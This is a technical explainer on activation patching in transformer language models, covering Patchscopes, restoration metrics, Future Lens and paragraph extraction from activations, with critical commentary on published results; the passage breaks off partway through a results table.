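# Moving single activations between runs of a sequence model as a causal test

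## How an activation is moved from one run to another

Activation patching is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the corresponding numbers with the saved ones. If the output of the second run shifts towards the output of the first, the difference between the two outputs depends on something in the saved numbers. Researchers also call the method causal tracing or interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, classify it as a variant of causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique that Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020.

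Many early users of this method wanted to find which layer, or which part of a layer, a model needs to recall a fact. With sequence models, researchers can also ask a narrower question about the state at a single position. A sequence model processes ordered data, such as the words of a text or the readings of a sensor, and computes an internal state at each position. A researcher can copy the state from one position into a run that lacks the original context, then measure how much of the original behaviour the new run reproduces.

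### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position. At every position the model holds a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, $h_i^{\ell}$. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does not compute this state afresh but adds to it:

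$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each position forms a query from its own state, compares it with a key at every position up to and including its own, and takes in a mixture of those positions' values, weighted by how well key and query match. The keys and values at layer $\ell$ come from the states one layer down, $h_j^{\ell-1}$. Models that generate text only look backwards, so nothing that comes later can alter an earlier position. Software exploits this by storing the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache and reusing them for each new token. (Some experiments transfer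 the keys or the values themselves instead of the hidden state.)

The model turns the top state at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### One transfer, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the state at the landmark's last token, after layer 10 of a 32-layer model, carries the landmark's identity. The transfer then goes like this:

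1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt (the source run) and save the state at the landmark's last token after layer 10.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the target run) as far as layer 10.
3. Overwrite the state at the landmark's last token with the saved one.
4. Let layers 11 to 32 compute as usual, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the undisturbed target run.

The continuation is whatever the model outputs after the overwrite. It may be one token, as here, or a whole paragraph.

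Until the model generates a different token, the overwrite can affect only layers 11 to 32, at the landmark's position and later ones. At the landmark's position, these layers now start from the foreign vector. At later positions, they can pick it up through attention, because the keys and values they read from the landmark's position now derive from it. Earlier positions keep all their states. Layers 1 to 9 at the landmark's position still have the Colosseum's states, and later positions in the prompt keep their own states through layer 10, which the model computes before the foreign vector can reach them. Once the model generates a different token, the change reaches the lowest layers too, because that token is the input at the next position.

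The inserted vector also changes after the move. Layers 11 and up still attend to the target prompt at that position and add their output to the vector, so the target's context gradually mixes with the source's.

These leftover states can spoil an experiment. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) took the state of a name such as "Paris Hilton" and placed it over a placeholder "x" in a prompt that invites Vicuna 13B to write a short description. With states from layers 1 to 6, the description changed from a kind of pasta to Hilton Hotels and then to the socialite. From layer 7 on, the model instead described a placeholder that stands for any concept. *Patchscopes* explains that later tokens could still attend to the "x" in the layers below the overwrite, and calls this placeholder contamination. It occurs only when the model generates several tokens, and it gets worse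 when the overwrite is at a higher layer, because more of the placeholder's layers remain below it.

In an all-layer transfer, the researcher saves the source's states at every layer, from the input embedding to the top, and imposes them at the target position. Every key and value that later tokens read at that position then comes from the source, but the position can no longer take in anything from the target prompt. If it is the last position of the prompt, only the tokens after the next one are informative. The logits for the next token depend only on the top state at that position, which is now the source's, so the model makes the source's prediction whatever the rest of the target prompt contains.

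Transferring activations at several layers at once also makes it harder to tell which layer an effect comes from. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL together and compared the effect with the sum of the effects from restoring each layer alone. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of restoring them together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that of the sum. They suspect that a joint transfer keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the layers, or that the layers together perform a computation that none performs alone. They advise starting with single layers.

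### The Patchscopes notation

Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed a notation general enough to cover nearly every experiment of this kind. Four things fix where the state comes from: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$, the model $\mathcal{M}$ and the layer $\ell$. Five more fix where it goes: the target prompt $T$, the position $i^*$, a map $f$, the target model $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the target layer $\ell^*$. With a bar over the target run's own states, replacement is

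$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

In the simplest case, $f$ is the identity, the source and target models are the same, and the layers match. Other choices reproduce older methods. If $\ell^*$ is the top layer, the model computes its next-token prediction directly from an intermediate state, a technique called the logit lens. If $f$ returns zeros, the transfer is an ablation, which deletes the state. Future Lens, a 2023 method for decoding several upcoming tokens from one state, changes the target prompt. If the source and target models differ, $f$ usually has to be an alignment map, a learned function that translates the source model's states into the target model's space.

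Researchers do not always overwrite. In an addition they leave the target's state in place and add a vector $v$ to it, typically a difference between two saved states, scaled by a number $\alpha$:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow \bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} + \alpha v$$

In a blend they put in a weighted mixture, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} + \lambda f(h_i^{\ell})$$

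The blend replaces the resident state with the incoming one at $\lambda = 1$ and leaves it unchanged at $\lambda = 0$. It is equivalent to adding $\alpha v$ to the resident state, where $v$ is the incoming state minus the resident state and $\alpha = \lambda$.

Plain replacement inserts a vector that the model computed in another run. Additions and blends can create vectors that no input would produce, and later layers may then respond in ways that reveal little about normal operation. Replacement can also cause this problem, because an ordinary activation can be off-distribution in combination with the activations around it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues in which patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

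### What an intervention adds to a probe

The older way to find out what a state contains is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from hidden states, such as the currency of the country in question. A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but the model itself may not use it. A transfer gives direct evidence of whether it does, because the model's own later layers have to extract the information.

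Probing and transfer can favor different layers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined how models work out who does what in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves (grammarians call this subject control). It compared the layer where a probe did best with the layer where transferred states did most to rescue the model's answer. In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the probe peaked at layer 18 and the transfer at layers 18 to 20. In the instruction-tuned version, the transfer peaked ten layers after the probe, so a researcher who chose the layer by probing would have tested that model at the wrong layer. The experiments scored each transfer by the rescue rate for states from correct donors minus the rate for states from wrong donors, which removes any effect that inserting a foreign vector would have regardless of its source. A transfer from a source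 that should make no difference, run only as a control, is called a sham transfer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two methods. To extract a country's currency from the state of the country's name, for example, they put the state into a short prompt that expresses the relation and let GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, complete it. Averaged over source layers, this found the currency in 51.0% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a trained probe. The transfer did significantly better on six of twelve tasks, while the probe did better on one, naming the broader class of an object, by 65.6% to 54.8%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the transfer, because six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples to train and test the probe on, and a transfer counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for any choice of target layer.

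The same researchers also give a more basic caution, that the layers above the overwrite can add knowledge. If the state of "United States" is put into a prompt about a country's largest city and the model outputs "New York City", the vector may have contained the city, or it may have contained only the country and later layers supplied the city. The experiment shows that the state, together with the model's remaining computation, is enough to produce the answer.

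### Scoring the continuation

When the continuation is a single token, the usual score starts from the logit difference. Take two candidate answers, $r$ for the clean prompt and $r'$ for the corrupted one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

"Clean" here simply means the prompt whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and "corrupted" the altered version. The restoration score then places the patched run on a scale between the two:

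$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the transfer. Then $R = (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$, so the transfer has restored three quarters of the gap. An $R$ of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration, but scores can fall outside that range.

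The same invented case shows why the choice of scale matters. If the two candidates share all the probability, the clean answer has probability 0.98 in the clean run, 0.12 in the corrupted run and 0.92 after the transfer. Measured in probability, the transfer closes 93% of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because the residual stream is a sum, and each component that writes to it can add a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. The same contribution may change the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

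The logit difference, the metric Heimersheim and Nanda prefer, can mislead when a transfer merely disrupts the model. If the model no longer favours either answer, the logit difference is 0 and the restoration score is $(0 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33$, even though the transferred state carried no information. They therefore advise looking at the logits of the individual answers as well. The score is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, because the denominator is then so small that a tiny shift yields a huge score. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops such pairs before averaging, which left 229 of 256 generated pairs in one of its tasks. It also compares the learned components it transfers with random vectors of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size would produce similar scores.

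The meaning of a score depends on the direction of the transfer. Putting a clean state into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean state is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that neither result implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the output back, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still produces it. Real models have similar redundancy. In some, when researchers disable one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention), other heads make up part of the loss, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

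If patching in a saved activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, the relevant information passes through that location, but the model may have computed it at lower layers or earlier positions in the sequence. A state saved at layer 20, for example, already contains the results of everything the clean run did at lower layers to produce it.

### What Zhang and Nanda found in 2023, and what came of it

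By 2023 activation patching was a standard tool, and nearly every paper had its own way of corrupting prompts and its own metric. Zhang and Nanda tested whether these differences mattered. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. The first, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 in their work on factual recall, adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. The second, symmetric token replacement, replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

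On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise. The peak almost disappeared when tokens were replaced instead. Across settings, it was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. This casts doubt on part of the evidence Meng and colleagues used to place factual recall in the middle layers. It does not show that noise always exaggerates effects, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave sharper results.

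To find out why the methods gave different results, the researchers used a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on it. Under noise, their attention was split between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers then restored the outputs of the heads that normally steer the copying heads, the logit difference returned to 1.04 under token replacement but only to 0.49 under noise. Noise seems to disrupt the circuit as well as remove the information. The researchers call this evidence tentative, which is fair because it comes from one circuit in a small model.

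The choice of metric also affects comparisons between positions. With token replacement, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. The same transfers therefore strongly support the claim that the model gathers information at one particular token under the first metric, and barely support it under the second. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the name task, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, which barely reached the detection threshold. For this reason, measuring probability missed one known harmful head that measuring logit difference detected.

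They advised using token replacement where possible, preferring logit difference to probability, and trying corrupting different tokens. They had tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters, and had moved activations only from the clean run to the corrupted one.

Most of these practices are still in use. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) again argues for logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda report that noise has largely fallen out of use, and they recommend computing several metrics and trusting logit difference most when they disagree. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of verb agreement across languages, the paired prompts differ only in the subject pronoun and the verb ending, and the score compares the logits of the two endings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning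 theory, also calls for control transfers of unrelated states, which many papers still omit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) says the field has no standard process for recording or checking such choices.

### How the effective position moves

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) gave OLMo-2-13B the source prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "linguist". The target prompt was the same except that "actor" replaced "linguist". They transferred one state at a time, at each of 14 positions and at every layer, and computed a restoration score for each transfer.

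In the early layers, replacing the state at the subject, "actor", with the one from "linguist" changed the answer. In the late layers, that replacement no longer had an effect, and replacing the state at the final "the", from which the model predicts the next word, changed the answer instead.

Both ends of this pattern follow from the architecture. The prompts differ in only one word, so swapping that word's embedding turns the target run into the source run. At the final position, the top-layer state determines the prediction. The experiment adds evidence of the step in between, where attention carries the subject's identity forward to the final position. This step also explains a null result that is easy to misread. When a transfer at "actor" in a late layer has no effect, the state there may still encode the word, but attention has already carried the relevant information to later positions,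 and nothing that affects the answer uses that state again. The first "the" in the sentence can serve as a sham transfer, because it precedes the subject and its states are identical in both runs.

Zhang and McCoy then replaced one of the two forward passes with arithmetic. For each layer, they trained an encoder that builds states from pairs such as "linguist, as subject". They used it to predict the difference between the two runs' states, then added that difference to one state to compute the other. The restoration scores correlated with those from ordinary patching at 0.9998 in OLMo-2-13B, and at least as closely in two other models. For prompts this uniform, then, adding the right difference vector has almost the same effect as replacing the state, though sentences with freer structure would be a harder test.

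A similar handover appears when the states come from two versions of one model. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between base models and their fine-tuned versions while both processed the same text. From layer 14 upwards, exchanging the states at the text itself had no effect in either direction, and the positions after the text carried the difference between the versions. Below layer 14, the text states contributed in the Apertus model family but not in OLMo 2, while the states at the instruction before the text contributed in both.

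A test at one layer can miss an effect or get its sign wrong. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, transfers into the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored −0.35 at layers 22 to 24 and +0.35 at layer 26 on sentences like "John persuaded Mary to leave", where Mary is the one who leaves.

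## One hidden state placed in a generic prompt

A language model learns by predicting the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single hidden state also carries information about later tokens. They moved one state from a long passage into a short, unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then continued the passage.

The experiment uses GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The running example is the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". The researchers save the state at "in" after some layer, run the model on a prompt such as "Please, tell me something about", and overwrite the state at "about" at the same layer. Nothing in that prompt points to New York, so if the model now continues with "New York City", the state at "in" carried enough information for the model to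 produce the name.

### The transfer in equations

Write $x = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$ for the source prompt, $c = [c_1, \dots, c_M]$ for the generic prompt, and $G$ for the model, which turns a sequence of tokens into a probability distribution over the next one. The source run gives $y_T = G(x)$. The transfer replaces the state at the generic prompt's last token:

$$\hat{y}_M = G(c \;\|\; h_M^{\ell} := h_T^{\ell})$$

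In the Patchscopes notation, the map $f$ is the identity and the source and target layers match. The closer $\hat{y}_M$ is to $y_T$, the more of the source's prediction the state has carried over.

For tokens further ahead, the researchers append the source's own continuation to both inputs and compare the distributions that follow:

$$y_{T+N} = G(x + [x_{T+1}, \dots, x_{T+N}])$$

$$\hat{y}_{M+N} = G(c + [x_{T+1}, \dots, x_{T+N}] \;\|\; h_M^{\ell} := h_T^{\ell})$$

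$N$ is how many tokens past the immediate next token the prediction is. In the example, "New" is at $N=0$, "York" at $N=1$ and "City" at $N=2$. To score "City", the researchers feed the model "New York" after the generic prompt, regardless of what it would have generated by itself. This teacher forcing complicates the results below.

Pal and colleagues tried four generic prompts:

- a request, "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", followed by an opening quotation mark
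- the start of a list, "The multi-tokens present here are", also followed by an opening quotation mark
- another list, "The concepts in this hidden state listed are:", followed by an opening parenthesis
- a description, "This state is describing about the following concept:", preceded by the marker that separates documents in GPT-J's training data

The foreign state goes in at the last token, which is a quotation mark, a parenthesis or a colon.

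### A trained prompt and two linear maps

A hand-written prompt may simply be a poor choice, so the researchers also trained prompts. A soft prompt is a row of vectors that stand in for token embeddings. Gradient descent can adjust them freely, so they need not correspond to any words. Pal and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt of ten vectors for each of the 28 layers and kept GPT-J's own weights frozen. The training minimised the divergence between the predictions after the transfer and those of the source run:

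$$c_{\text{opt}}^{(\ell)} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}_{M+N}\,;\,y_{T+N})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Prompts trained for $N=1$ worked best and also did well at the other distances, but prompts trained for other distances did poorly at $N=1$.

For comparison, the researchers trained two linear maps that involve no transfer. One predicts the top-layer state $N$ positions later, and GPT-J's output layer turns that state into a token:

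$$\hat{h}_{T+N}^{L} = f_\theta(h_T^{\ell})$$

The other skips the output layer and predicts the logits of all 50,400 vocabulary tokens directly:

$$\hat{z}_{T+N} = g_\theta(h_T^{\ell})$$

Each layer and each distance has its own pair of maps. Unlike the transfers, the maps receive only the saved state and no tokens of the continuation.

### Results on 1,000 test tokens

The text came from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection on which GPT-J was trained. Pal and colleagues trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions and the soft prompts on 10,000 of these. They tested on 1,000 positions with an average of 535 tokens of preceding text. To simplify the analysis, they used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This selection favours predictable text, so the scores would probably be lower on an unfiltered sample.

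The researchers used two scores. Precision at 1 is the share of cases in which a method's top token is also GPT-J's top token in the source run. Surprisal is the negative log of the probability that the source run assigns to the method's top token, so a low value means even a wrong guess was plausible. The table gives each method's best precision at 1 over all layers, in percent, with its best surprisal in parentheses.

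| Method | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 (0.6) | 48.4 (4.5) | 43.7 (4.4) | 46.9 (3.9) |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 (0.6) | 20.8 (8.8) | 30.0 (6.5) | 36.5 (5.7) |
| Linear map to a future state | 98.0 (0.8) | 29.2 (14.1) | 19.0 (13.2) | 15.8 (13.1) |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 (0.9) | 27.5 (15.3) | 19.4 (14.4) | 14.7 (14.2) |
| Bigram model | – | 20.1 | – | – |

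(The published table labels only three of its four columns. The first must be $N=0$, because the paper's abstract reports an accuracy above 48% for tokens beyond the next one.)

High scores at $N=0$ are expected, because the top-layer state at the last position determines the next token in any prompt. At $N=1$ the learned prompt scores 48.4%, more than twice the score of the bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one using counts from 900,000 Pile documents. The fixed, hand-written prompts beat the bigram model by only 0.7 points, or seven test tokens, which is well within sampling error. They therefore provide almost no evidence that the state carries more information at this distance than bigram counts do.

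The fixed prompts have much lower surprisal than the linear maps, even at $N=1$, where the prompts are less accurate. A likely reason is that their guesses still come from a full language model, so the wrong ones tend to be reasonable text.

Accuracy also rises with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. At $N=1$ the learned prompt is right in 26% of cases when the model's confidence is below 30%, 57% between 30 and 60%, 77% between 60 and 90%, and 95% above 90%. Pal and colleagues conclude that users can generally trust the decoded tokens when the model is confident. But confident predictions often complete set phrases or half-finished words, where a bigram model would also do better than usual, and the paper gives the bigram score only for the whole test set.

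The successes don't seem to come mainly from long names like "New York City", since the researchers found slightly lower accuracy on named entities of several tokens (44%, 42% and 37% at the three distances). The learned prompt gained most over the linear maps when the last source token was a lowercase word with a space before it (51.9%, against 26.4% for the better map) or had at least four characters. In the paper's table, the learned prompt did worse than both linear maps on uppercase tokens without a preceding space (23.3%, against 26.3% and 29.2%), although the researchers claim an advantage for every type of token. This category has only about two dozen test cases, so the exception means little.

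The researchers also used the learned prompts to build a viewer that decodes four tokens from every state in a text. For "Marty McFly from", the states at "from" decode to places such as Australia or Boston in the early layers. A link to a film appears around layer 6, and by layer 25 the state decodes to "Back to the Future" with high confidence.

### How much the supplied tokens contribute

"York" is a likely next token after "Tell me something about New", with or without a state from the Madison Square Garden text. Teacher forcing therefore helps a great deal in the paper's main example.

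The scores suggest that this help from the supplied tokens is widespread. The linear maps receive no continuation tokens, and the accuracy of the map to a future state falls from 29.2% at $N=1$ to 15.8% at $N=3$. Over the same distances, the accuracy of the fixed prompts rises from 20.8% to 36.5%. This rise probably comes from the supplied tokens, since the model has three correct ones to work from at $N=3$ and only one at $N=1$. A single state seems unlikely to carry more about a token four places ahead than about one two places ahead. The learned prompt's scores may stay nearly level because the state contributes less at each step while the supplied tokens contribute more.

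Pal and colleagues report that the learned prompt beats the best baseline by 24.8% on average. Comparing the learned prompt with the better linear map at each distance in the table gives almost exactly that number, in percentage points. The fixed prompts are the fairer comparison because they receive the same supplied tokens. The learned prompt leads them by 27.6 points at $N=1$ but only 10.4 at $N=3$.

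Pal and colleagues state the procedure in their equations and training objective, but they do not measure what the supplied tokens contribute. A direct test would run the same prompt and supplied tokens with no transfer, or with a sham transfer from an unrelated passage. The experiment already contains a version of this test. Later positions read the state at the end of the prompt through attention in the layers above it, and layer 28 is the last layer. A transfer there can change the next token but nothing after it, so the layer 28 scores at $N=1$ and beyond show how well the prompt and supplied tokens do alone. Pal and colleagues plot these scores but do not discuss them as a control.

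The bigram baseline covers part of the gap. If it predicts $x_{T+2}$ from $x_{T+1}$, as a bigram model normally would, it uses the same supplied token as the transfer. But it is a weak comparison, because GPT-J encodes far more about English than a table of word pairs does, and the transferred state almost certainly reveals $x_T$ as well. A stricter baseline would give GPT-J only the last two tokens. For $N=2$ and $N=3$, the paper has no such baseline.

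Teacher forcing is still useful because, when a model generates freely, a wrong first token makes everything after it go wrong too, and the later scores mostly measure that first mistake. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) measures future-token information with speculative decoding, in which a model drafts several tokens at once and then verifies them. A drafted token is useful only if the ones before it were right, so this score excludes tokens that a method could guess only when given the correct preceding tokens. However, the method adds training with special mask tokens to extract the information, so its results do not describe a model without that training.

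### Why accuracy peaks in the middle layers

The learned prompt is most accurate at layer 14 of 28, whereas accuracy on the immediate next token peaks at the last layer. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers encode information about later tokens.

The architecture alone would make scores decline towards the top layers. A state placed at layer 14 can influence later positions through attention in 14 further layers, one placed at layer 26 through only two, and one placed at layer 28 through none. A late state could therefore contain the whole phrase "New York City" and still score badly.

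The linear maps do not have this problem, and they work best at a different layer. At layer 14, the map to a future state is right for 24.9% of short tokens and 24.4% of longer ones, well below its best overall score of 29.2%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, also trained linear maps to the following position and found the clearest forecasts in late layers, although they looked only at the words after "a" and "an". So the peak at layer 14 shows where a transferred state most affects later tokens, which need not be where the information is strongest.

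### What a trained prompt may add

A soft prompt is trained on data, as a probe is, so some of its accuracy may come from the training. The prompt is the same for every source state at a given layer, so it cannot itself contain "York" for one passage and "Angeles" for another. It also has only about 41,000 trainable values (ten vectors of 4,096 numbers), against roughly 17 million in the linear map to a future state and 206 million in the map to the vocabulary. If accuracy depended only on the number of trainable values, the linear maps would be more accurate. But maps that large can overfit 100,000 examples, which would make the learned prompt look better by comparison.

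The learned prompt can prepare GPT-J to continue Pile text well from whatever tokens the researchers supply, which would raise the score for any source state, even an irrelevant one. The success of $N=1$ prompts at $N=2$ and $N=3$ is weak evidence that the prompts do something more general than fit one distance, but the additional supplied tokens make the larger distances easier anyway. Testing the trained prompts with states from the wrong passages would show how much the score depends on the source state, but the paper reports no such test. Pal and colleagues describe the learned prompt as a way of making information accessible through the model's own parameters.

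Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned that the layers above a transfer can add knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined how far this undermines methods that turn activations into text. They ran Patchscopes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct with six kinds of question, such as naming a country's currency. They then gave the same models the original text and the question, with no transferred activation. Llama averaged 64% and Ministral 68% from the text alone, compared with 38% and 27% with Patchscopes.

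The comparison is uneven because a full text holds more information than one vector does, but it shows that the questions can be answered from the input alone. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from a single activation and to answer the questions from that reconstruction. This method matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. A hidden state can therefore contain a rough copy of the text the model has just read, and the receiving run can derive the answer from that copy.

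Those experiments tested facts rather than upcoming tokens, but the same ambiguity applies to *Future Lens*. The upper layers of the target run may compute "New York City" from a state that encodes only "Madison Square Garden" and the fact that a location should follow.

### When a fixed prompt fails

If the model does not produce the source's continuation after a transfer into a fixed prompt, the state may still contain the information. Pal and colleagues trained prompts because the information "may just be less prominent". At $N=1$, their best learned prompt was right in 484 of the 1,000 cases and their best fixed, hand-written prompt in 208, so the learned prompt succeeded in at least 276 cases where the fixed one failed. Some of that gain may come from the training rather than the state, for the reasons above.

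Four examples are too few to show how much the choice of fixed prompt matters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a prompt that repeats random tokens in the form "tok → tok" and placed the foreign state at the end. Without any training, this prompt recovered the model's immediate next token better than a trained linear map did, from layer 10 upwards, in all four models they tried, including GPT-J. Their result covers only $N=0$, but it makes it likely that better wording would also raise the fixed-prompt scores at larger distances. If a learned prompt fails, that doesn't prove the information is absent from the state, since the training may have settled on a poor solution.

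### Newer models and longer distances

*Future Lens* covers one model, mostly English text and four tokens, limits that Pal and colleagues acknowledge. Kim and Lee applied its linear method to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B, in a case where the correct next token depends on a later one. English uses "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound, so predicting the following word helps a model choose the article. From the state that predicts the article, their maps placed the following word among the top five guesses in about 90% of cases at the best layers, far more often than at randomly chosen tokens. They included only cases where the model predicted both the article and the word correctly, so these scores are not comparable with the 29.2% in GPT-J.

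They then tested whether the model uses the forecast. They had found a direction in the token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They carried this direction back through the linear map to the earlier position and set the state's component along it to the average for the opposite article. At the best layers, this flipped roughly 84 to 90% of the model's choices between "a" and "an". *Future Lens* included no such test and showed only that another run could use the state.

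The evidence is still indirect. "An" almost always precedes a vowel sound, so a map trained on these cases could infer the vowel partly from the model's existing preference for "an". The direction carried back might then represent the article as much as the forecast. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they infer the mechanism from an auxiliary probe and have not identified the exact computations behind it.

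A model trained to predict the next token can come to hold information about later tokens in several ways. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe two routes in addition to direct training on the next token. Errors at later positions can train an earlier state through attention, which they call pre-caching. And because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, a feature that helps at one position also appears at others where it has no immediate use. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. It concludes that in small models, the features that help with the current token mostly happen to help with later tokens too. A successful transfer is compatible with any of these origins, so it is not evidence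 of pre-caching.

How far ahead the information reaches depends on the text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed hidden states during written-out reasoning to predict tokens up to eight steps ahead. The top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps, but accuracy then fell, most clearly on tests of factual knowledge. The linear maps in *Future Lens* showed a similar decline, while the fixed prompts showed a rise. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that generated strings from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models that had to find a path still carried a comparatively large amount about later tokens.

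## The state at a paragraph break placed in an empty prompt

*Future Lens* looked no more than four tokens ahead and used teacher forcing, supplying the true tokens along the way. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on a whole paragraph. They saved the activations at a paragraph break, put them into a prompt with no content, and let the model write freely. Without the help of teacher forcing, the output is harder to score, because two paragraphs can make the same points in different words and a count of matching tokens would miss most successes.

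### A thousand texts with a change of topic

The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The researchers prompted it to write a paragraph of a set length on one topic and then a paragraph on another, without headings or comments. They generated 50 texts for each of 20 topic pairs, or 1,000 texts. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps the model close to its most likely wording. A double newline, which is a single token in Gemma, separates the two paragraphs.

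The model computes its state at the paragraph break after processing the first paragraph and before the first word of the second. Because the topic changes there, a state that only summarised the preceding text would point to the wrong topic. The researchers copied the state at every layer from this token to the double newline in a prompt that otherwise contained only the start-of-text marker. They then let Gemma write and compared the result with the original second paragraph.

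In the new run, later tokens have access only to the opening marker, the transferred position and whatever the model has written since, not to the request or the first paragraph. The transfer still moves far more than *Future Lens* did, because it copies a state for each of the 42 layers instead of a single vector.

The paragraph break looked like a natural place to test because, in a preliminary measurement, Gemma's tokens around the change of topic attended almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. But the researchers combined all heads and averaged over layers, so a few heads could attend to the request and supply the second topic while barely affecting the result.

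To score the new paragraphs, Pochinkov and colleagues used an embedding model, a network that turns a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Theirs was all-mpnet-base-v2. For the vectors $u$ and $v$ of two texts, the cosine similarity and the cosine distance are

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{dist}(u,v)=1-\mathrm{sim}(u,v)$$

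A distance of 0 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Unrelated texts usually score close to 1.

### Why the empty prompt needs a hint

Because the transfer includes the top layer, the new run draws its first token from the same probabilities as the source run. If that token is "Renewable", the model will probably write about renewable energy even with no other information. Compared only with an empty prompt with no transferred state, this result would make the state appear to contain information about the rest of the paragraph, although it shows only that the state predicts the next token.

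Pochinkov and colleagues dealt with this by adding the first one or two words of the true paragraph, which they call "cheat" tokens, to the empty prompt. The table shows the mean cosine distance to the original paragraph over the 1,000 texts.

| How the model generated the paragraph | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.973 | 0.060 |
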